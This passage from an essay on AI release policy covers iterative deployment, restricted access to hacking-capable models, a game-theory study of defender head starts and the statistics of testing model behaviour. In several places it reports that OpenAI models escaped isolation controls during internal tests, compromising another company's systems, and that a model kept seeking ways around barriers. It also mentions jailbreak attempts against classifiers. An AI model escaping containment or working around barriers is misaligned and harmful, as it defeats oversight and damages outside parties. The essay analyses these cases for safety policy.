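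The last condition is that the first failures are small. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A firm cannot sensibly plan to learn from the first serious attack, and if it had released the model's weights, it could not stop a second. Agents may cause harm even before release. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that, in internal tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

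Experience with agents also tests the premise that a firm learns from each system about the next. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, whereas the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. Years of experience with those earlier models had not led OpenAI to develop a test for this behaviour. OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, because limited and monitored use let it find the fault in time to pause access, write new tests and add safeguards. The episode is good evidence for small, closely monitored trials but offers little support for a public launch, since the users were OpenAI's own staff.

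### How far OpenAI has qualified the policy in 2026

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still supported iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called it one of the most important things the company had worked out and said the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced. He added that it could not be the only safety strategy, and that OpenAI might sometimes have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience", meaning it would allow users less freedom to make society safer.

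OpenAI also faced outside pressure to go more slowly. In June the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI released the model widely in July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

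The largest change came in August. On the 7th, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its internal safety policy. Eleven days later, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for the latest models it meant to release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

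In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said it would now require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas its earlier statements had focused on the decision to release. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

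After the pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, with extra protections against misuse and misbehaviour. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. In 2022, OpenAI had instead argued for moving early because of what it would learn.

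Altman's position had shifted as well. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. This is close to requiring control before release, and it also covers training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September and was more guarded. It said firms should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but it treated full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards.

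OpenAI had already accepted the stricter rule for the most powerful systems, writing in *AI progress and recommendations* that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. In 2026 it began to apply parts of this rule to models it was about to sell. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, so OpenAI now has to do much of the learning before it releases a model to the public.

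Limiting use at first to a few thousand closely monitored employees makes early mistakes less dangerous, but it gives up some of what made the original argument for release persuasive, because those employees will not try everything that hundreds of millions of strangers will. OpenAI now accepts that loss more often for its most capable models, and it later canceled the release of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behavior.

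## The case for controlling access instead of behaviour

A firm that cannot limit what a model does may still be able to limit who uses it. Supporters of this middle position accept that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, so they would first give access to people who have a good use for the model and little reason to abuse it, then to others as safeguards improve. OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to models that can find and exploit flaws in well-protected computer systems.

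### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes, which it released from smallest to largest over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, for research on detecting machine writing |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
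| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detection program |

OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first because the larger ones wrote more coherent text, which would be more useful to someone producing fake news or automating abuse on social media. According to Solaiman and colleagues, each delay gave OpenAI's staff time to study the risks of one version before deciding about the next, and gave the public time to grow warier of what it read.

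OpenAI let four outside groups study GPT-2 under contract. Each group could use the model only for approved research and could not share it. The groups had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

Some research on GPT-2 produced worrying results. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories picked from the model's better attempts. Readers found the stories credible about 66% of the time when the 355-million-parameter version wrote them, and about 75% of the time when the two larger versions did, which was close to the score for real New York Times articles. A terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies, and the model quickly picked up the nuances of each.

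OpenAI found much less evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2 in practice. Staff monitoring online forums saw people discuss misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had started the discussion. It could not observe governments or organised criminals in the same way, and it knew several governments had experimented with language models.

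Other people were also reproducing GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model that August, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because a determined person could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

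The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 fits Altman's later view that the worry was misplaced, but it also fits the view that the delay helped people prepare. OpenAI had no all-at-once release of GPT-2 to compare with the staged one. The staged release also gave the company little lasting control, because it published the weights at every step.

### CTRL

The business software company Salesforce released its own model in full in 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes the Salesforce model, which had 1.63 billion parameters and was then the largest anyone had made public. The paper presents it as a model for "controllable generation", which sounds like what a cautious firm would want.

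The control comes from labels. Salesforce put a code at the start of each piece of training text to name its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. CTRL learns how probable each token is, given the code c as well as the tokens before it:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

A user who types a code therefore gets text in the style of that source. The opening words "A knife" produced screams and sobbing under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the Reviews code. Adding a rating of 1.0 to the Reviews code produced complaints. Users could also make up the web address of a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush if the address contained the year 2007, and about Barack Obama if it contained 2014.

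Keskar and colleagues write that the codes let "human users" control the text more easily, but the codes gave Salesforce no say over which code anyone chose. A seller could use an existing code to generate a thousand five-star reviews for a bad product. Solaiman and colleagues likewise pointed out that control codes make it easier to produce convincing news stories and reviews.

Before the release, Salesforce's research team worked through scenarios of malicious use, and experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, reviewed the plan. Keskar and colleagues argued for publication on the grounds of scientific openness, and said that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record for technologies with many uses. They published a code of conduct with the model and asked users to email them about what they were doing with it. They admitted that the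 code had no legal force, and Salesforce had no means of stopping anyone who ignored it.

### Structured access

Anyone who wanted GPT-2 or CTRL could eventually download it. Shevlane's structured access limits people to using a hosted model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. This stops short of downloadable weights on Solaiman's scale. The firm can then give one user the full model and another a filtered version, and it can change those decisions later.

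Vetting users takes work. OpenAI negotiated each GPT-2 research agreement in detail, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a firm might instead vet a partner once and then give it several models on the same terms. The access programmes of 2026 work much like this.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

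Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill with software, so the firm could hardly have removed the danger without making the model a worse programmer. Anthropic wrote in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Because the firm could not control the model's behaviour well enough, it limited who could use the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison considered the risks credible and the extra time for trusted teams reasonable.

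The roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their first weeks. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

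Repairs went more slowly. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the standard 90 days for fixing a flaw had only just begun, and that it might have missed some fixes.

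In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost nothing had been patched. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was better than at least Anthropic's own earlier model. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had good reason to wait, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. But a firm that restricts access also restricts who can check its claims, and OpenAI's contracts for GPT-2 had the same effect.

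Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later, it released a new model in two forms, with safeguards that depend on who the user is. The public got Claude Fable 5, which works with separate AI systems called classifiers. When these detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

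Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the firm could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, but said the technique it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other firms' public models could also find.

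Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 27 June that the government had approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for trusted defenders while Fable 5 remained under the order. Officials were presumably less worried about a short list of known users than about the general public. By September both were available again in updated versions, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

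In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for based on their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models still block most security work. In November Anthropic offered the next version, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the US public sector. In about seven months, the firm had moved from withholding a whole model from the public to withholding particular abilities.

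### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme would get the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

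A lead of a few days gives defenders little time, since the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch. The limit on hacking abilities matters more because it stayed in place after the public launch.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from ordinary users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its safety overview. This lets the firm be stricter with those users without refusing the same requests from everyone else, but it depends on flagging the right people. A patient attacker could avoid being flagged by behaving well until making the request that matters.

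### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical game to study the head start that programmes like Glasswing give defenders. Security researchers already provide a similar head start when they find a flaw, usually by telling the software's maker 90 days before they tell the public. This protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw in the meantime, and AI makes it more likely that they will. Landolt and colleagues therefore ask when the laboratory that built the AI should release it to each side.

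The game runs as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model at once, and the attacker gets it W weeks later. If W is zero, the model is public from the start. The laboratory may also keep the model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo.
2. The defender and the attacker then race for 48 weeks over one to three flaws, and each attempts one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.
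3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. Only shipping a finished patch always succeeds.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each attack does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users who have not installed the patch. About 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes nine weeks.
5. A computer solves the game backwards from the last week, assuming that both sides play as well as they can. This gives the defender's welfare, u, for every possible window. It is a negative number made up of the damage and a small cost for each step the defender takes.
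6. The laboratory picks the window that gives the highest value of U = u − cW, where c is its own cost for each week of delay.

A step that succeeds with probability k each week takes 1/k weeks on average. The paper puts Mythos Preview's weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of writing an exploit at 0.26, so an attacker who has the model needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or seven weeks. The same sum for other pairings, with a single flaw, gives these averages:

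| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker goes from four weeks behind the defender to three weeks ahead. Giving defenders access first puts them back in front.

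The pattern is the same in the full game. When both sides got each new model, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improved to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides and hardly at all on the level they share. An embargo does not help, because it leaves both sides with the older model and creates no gap.

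With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the abilities at random, 150 times for each of four model upgrades. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these trials.

The ability estimates are the weakest part. GPT-5.1 made them from benchmark results by playing all five experts on a panel, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, so the five could easily share the same mistakes. The random trials would not reveal shared mistakes, because they used the spread of the panel's own estimates.

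The attacker's advantage depends heavily on these estimates. Landolt and colleagues attribute it to the defender's longer list of steps, but the list was just as long with GPT-4o, when the defender was ahead on average. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the panel's figure for writing exploits rose more than sixfold, while that for writing patches rose less than fourfold. If the next model helps more with patching, giving it to both sides might favour the defender. The weekly steps may also be too slow. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw.

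Two of the game's assumptions are unrealistic. The first is that the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and wants to do as much damage as possible. Real criminals would skip attacks that do not pay, so this assumption overstates the harm. The second is full observability, which means the defender can always see how far the attacker has got. No real defender can, so this assumption is too optimistic. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither assumption changes the case for a head start, but they did not solve a version of the game without them.

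The figure of 24 weeks is even less certain. Nobody outside the laboratory knows what a week of delay costs it, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and set the cost, c, at 0.05, one of the values for which a limited head start is the best choice. The window shrinks as the cost rises. They say the game identifies a strategy, not an exact number of weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, well short of 24 weeks. But Fable 5's classifiers kept its hacking abilities from the public, so some of the gap remained. The game cannot represent this because its attacker gets either the whole model or none of it.

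### Approved users and badly behaved models

Access control reduces misuse much more than it reduces behaviour risk. Fewer customers means fewer accidents, but each one may be worse because Glasswing's partners run banks, cloud services and operating systems, where a single mistake can affect millions of people.

A model can also do harm before it has any customers. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests. Vetting customers would not have prevented this.

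Defenders of access control can reply that security teams are better than most people at noticing and containing a fault, and that a firm can combine access control with other measures. For example, OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour whenever outside customers have Astra use tools, and it tested how well Astra stays within its authorised scope. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it concede that choosing the right customers is not enough.

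### Who gets in

A firm that controls access also decides who benefits. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The launch partners for Anthropic's Glasswing include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gain an advantage over smaller competitors that Anthropic did not invite. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that sharing models privately could harm researchers with little computing power, and said that commercial firms should avoid conflicts of interest when they do it.

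Anthropic's supporters can answer that the benefits spread well beyond the partners. Everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes, whether or not they have heard of Mythos. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security organisations, and since October security teams have been able to apply for access without an invitation. These steps help people who use widely shared software, but do less for a hospital that runs its own old programs and has nobody to fill in the application.

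Some critics would rather have regulators decide, as the MAIAM proposal recommends. The US order of June 2026 is a discouraging example. Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. A week later, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco, could still use the preview version. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. Such a law would help prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would not settle whether one government should decide which foreign defenders get the best tools.

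### When an equal model is open

Restricting access to one model stops protecting anyone once attackers can download another that is just as capable. Students at Brown University needed about six months to publish their version of GPT-2. Anthropic expected many companies to soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and rivals may release theirs with weaker safeguards or none.

A restricted model can also leak, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that the risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. Hosted access greatly reduces this risk because partners never hold the weights and can leak only a password, which the firm can cancel. Thieves could still steal the weights from the firm.

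Supporters accept that the protection is temporary, but say it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers catch up. Its value depends on how fast defenders make those repairs. In late May 2026, 455 of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched as far as it knew, and it had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. If someone had published an equally capable model that week, attackers could have used it to look for these nearly 1,300 unfixed flaws.

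## How far a language model's behaviour can be constrained

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted who could use their strongest models because they could not constrain the models' behaviour tightly enough. Requiring firms to tightly constrain a model before releasing it would prevent release permanently if such constraint is impossible, but would give engineers a target to work towards if it is only difficult.

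Whether a firm can tightly constrain a language model depends largely on whether "tightly" means with a guarantee or only with a low enough failure rate. Nobody can check every possible exchange, so a firm has to judge the model from samples, and recent work shows how much it can rule out that way.

### Dialogue as a control process

Control theory is the mathematics engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft by choosing their inputs. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Apple, apply it to generative models. They point out that people who try to steer a model towards some kind of output usually assume that some input will produce it, and they offer a way to check this assumption.

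They describe a conversation with four ingredients:

- **The state, x.** The opening text is x₀, and the model's reply at turn t is xₜ.
- **The input, u.** This is whatever the user types at each turn.
- **The model, φ.** It turns the conversation so far into the next reply, so xₜ = φ(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; u₀, …, uₜ₋₁).
- **The measurement, h.** It turns a reply into a number or a label, yₜ = h(xₜ). A program might count the characters, or a classifier might score the formality of the text from 0 to 1.

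The reachable set for a given opening contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce by turn t. The controllable set contains the measurements that users can reach from every opening. In this technical sense, a model is controllable over a range of outputs if users can get any output in that range, however the conversation began.

Requiring control from every opening is demanding, so Cheng and colleagues let the tester ignore a small share of openings, α. In their example, a conversation can start with a blank, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user asks for a sentence of one to ten words. Suppose users can get sentences of two, three, five and eight words from three of the four openings each, though the three can differ by length. Those four lengths make up the controllable set if α is 25%, but none of them belongs to it if α is zero.

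A model also cannot be expected to match exact values, because it writes in whole tokens and may never produce a text with a formality of exactly one third. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort measurements into bins and ask only whether the model can produce a text that falls in the right bin. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale has ten bins.

### What a sample can rule out

To estimate a reachable set, the tester picks inputs at random, runs the conversation, notes which bin the result falls into and repeats this m times. Cheng and colleagues prove that the sample is large enough if

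m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here N is the number of bins. The tester chooses p, the smallest probability worth worrying about, and treats any bin that comes up less often than that as out of reach. The tester also chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the sample misses a bin it should have found. The formula needs no knowledge of how the model works. The proof is short:

1. If a bin has a probability of at least p, a single sample misses it with a probability of at most 1 − p.
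2. All m samples miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m.
3. The chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N × (1 − p)^m.
4. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives the second term in the formula. The first term is there because m samples cannot land in more than m bins.

For the formality scale, N is 10, and Cheng and colleagues set both p and δ to 0.05. The second term is then log(0.005) / log(0.95), or 103.3, so the tester needs 104 samples. They checked this on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by comparing 200 repetitions of the test with a sample of 10,000 replies. The guarantee held, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

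For a firm deciding whether to release a model, Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. But a firm with millions of users cannot ignore a failure that happens once in 20 conversations. To detect failures as rare as one in a million, with δ still at 0.05, it needs log(0.025) / log(0.999999), or about 3.7 million samples. The next table applies the formula to several cases with the same δ.

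| Number of bins (N) | Rarest outcome to detect (p) | Samples needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20 | 104 |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 149 |
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 72 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1 billion | 3.7 billion |

Using ten times as many bins for finer detail requires only 45 more samples, but ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many samples. Yet rare failures are the ones that matter most to a firm with a very large number of users.

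The last row of the table is a standard that regulators use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could show by test flights alone that an aircraft meets this standard. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to behave identically every time, and engineers model how each system can fail. Developers of language models cannot yet do the equivalent, because no short rule governs what a model will write.

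Better statistics can reduce the number of samples that testing needs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated failure rates near one in 10,000 from only 500. A twentyfold reduction from 3.7 million would still leave about 184,000 samples, and it is unclear whether the reduction holds for failures that rare, because they checked their estimates only against runs of 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from 900 test requests to forecast the highest risk that would turn up among 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but an error of a factor of ten could mean expecting ten failures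 a day and getting 100.

All these figures depend on how the tester chooses the inputs. The probability p in Cheng and colleagues' formula applies only to inputs chosen the same way, and Jones and colleagues assume that test requests resemble real ones. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Sampling a language model's outputs can show that it is capable of producing unsafe ones, but sampling alone cannot prove that it never will, however many of the sampled outputs are safe. A firm can instead test whether the model stays below a chosen failure rate for a specified population of users, which is expensive but possible.

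### How well users could steer small models

Cheng and colleagues used their method on three open language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In the main experiment, a program prompted the model for a story with a given level of formality, and a classifier scored the story's formality. If the score missed the target, the program gave the model both the target and the score, then prompted it again, for up to five turns.

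They set α to 10%, so an output counted as controllable if users could get it from at least 90% of openings. A second formula gives the number of openings to try:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the error the tester will tolerate in the final set, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it. With α at 0.1, ε at 0.05 and 95% overall confidence, testing one model on one task takes about 60 openings and 200 samples from each, or about 12,500 conversations.

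When the first request contained no examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality scale within five turns, and all leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM did not. Feedback often made the models overshoot. In one conversation, the program asked Qwen for a story that was 96.31% formal. Qwen wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. When it was told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once".

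The table gives the share of each range that users could control after five turns, with five examples in the first request.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0% to 100% | Not all | All | All |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| An average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

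No model did best at every task, and success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. Qwen was perfect with even and odd numbers but could hardly vary its word length, and it tended to use stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM usually gave the right kind of number but failed the controllability test because its answers depended on how the conversation had begun, which a firm measuring only average accuracy would have missed.

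Image generators did worse. When Cheng and colleagues asked for between zero and 20 objects on a white background, the best generator, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the level requested (correlation below 0.1). A user who wanted a particular saturation would therefore have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

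Larger Qwen models were easier to steer. The controllable share of the formality scale rose steadily with size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. A guarantee applies only to the inputs, openings and measurement the tester chose, and changing any of them requires a new test. The method treats the model as a closed box, so it can find a failure of control but cannot explain the cause. It also becomes impractical when the outputs vary in many ways at once and the tester wants fine detail, which is why they suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. The models tested were tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages in the table are not estimates for the models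 firms now sell, although the formula applies to a model of any size.

### The user's control and the firm's

GenCtrl measures whether users can get the outputs they want. A firm also wants some outputs to be impossible for anyone to get, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Let R(x₀) be the set of outputs reachable from opening x₀, W the outputs that users want, and F the outputs that the firm forbids. Users have full control if W lies inside R(x₀) for every opening, so they care about the intersection of the reachable sets. The firm has full control only if no opening can lead to any output in F, so it has to consider the union of those sets. If a forbidden output is reachable from one opening in 1,000, it is outside the controllable set and users would rightly call it hard to get, but the firm has still failed because somebody will start from that opening.

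Unreliable steering therefore does little to reassure a cautious firm, because a model that often fails to do what its users ask can still produce output the firm has forbidden, sometimes for a user who never asked for it.

Better steerability can make the firm's problem worse. Suppose outputs fall into ten bins and the firm forbids one. If users can reliably reach six of the ten, chosen at random, there is a 60% chance that the forbidden bin is among them. If they can reach all ten, they can reach the forbidden one unless the firm has specifically removed it. Similarly, a model that can match any tone on request helps a bank write to its customers, but it also helps a fraudster impersonate the bank. Since steerability rose with size in the Qwen experiments, a firm that trains a larger model to please its users may have more to block.

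Steerability can also help the firm, which trains the model and writes its standing instructions. A model that follows instructions well should follow those. But a user, or a document the model reads, may give instructions that conflict with the firm's. The firm then needs the model to follow some instructions and ignore others, and GenCtrl does not measure how well a model does this. Safeguards against deliberate misuse remain imperfect.

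### How consistent current models are

To control a model's behaviour, a firm also needs the model to act the same way each time. If the model follows a rule in 97 conversations out of 100, the firm has influenced its behaviour without keeping it within a limit.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 recent models. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. Each model answered every question six times. The team used those answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

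The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. This stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

The kind of failure matters to a firm as much as the number of failures. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better because it kept getting the same few questions wrong. A tester can find such a fault with one try, and a developer can then work on it. An error that appears once in six tries is easier to miss. Across all 18 models, repeated and occasional errors each accounted for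 roughly half of the shortfall.

Two of the results suggest that consistency is hard but possible to achieve. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Firms can also make a model somewhat more consistent by letting it reason for longer, which raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 35% to 68%. However, extra reasoning did little for questions about pictures, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

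Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores understate how reliable current models are in everyday use. People are not perfectly consistent either. Volunteers working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, even though the team had removed any question that fewer than three in four people could answer. The exam tests whether answers are correct, which is only part of keeping to a firm's rules.

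Agents' reliability has improved more slowly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University scored 15 models on how consistently they worked, how well they coped with disruption and how accurately they judged their own chances of success. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose quickly but reliability rose only a little. The researchers left harm out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get a good average. The newest models in *Humanity's First Exam* came out after their study, so the gap may have narrowed.

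A model can also be consistent more broadly, showing the same degree of caution in different jobs. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a simulated drone through wind, rank patients by urgency and invest money. The models also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, though in the drone task only after the flight. The researchers could then distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that recognises it and acts boldly anyway.

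Most of the models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it made the same kind of decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 did so 80% of the time overall and 66% with patients. Five of the six models also kept the same order of caution from task to task, so those that were more cautious with money were also more cautious with drones. A firm could therefore learn something about how a model would behave in a new job from how it behaved in an old one.

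The sixth model, Grok 4, was the most cautious with patients and money and the boldest with the drone. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks when they exclude it. When they include it, the drone rankings have no statistically significant relation to the other two. A firm that tested all six models on patients and money, then picked the most cautious to fly a drone, would have picked the least cautious one for that task. The models' sensitivity to rising danger also changed from task to task, even for those whose general caution did not.

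### The same model under different instructions

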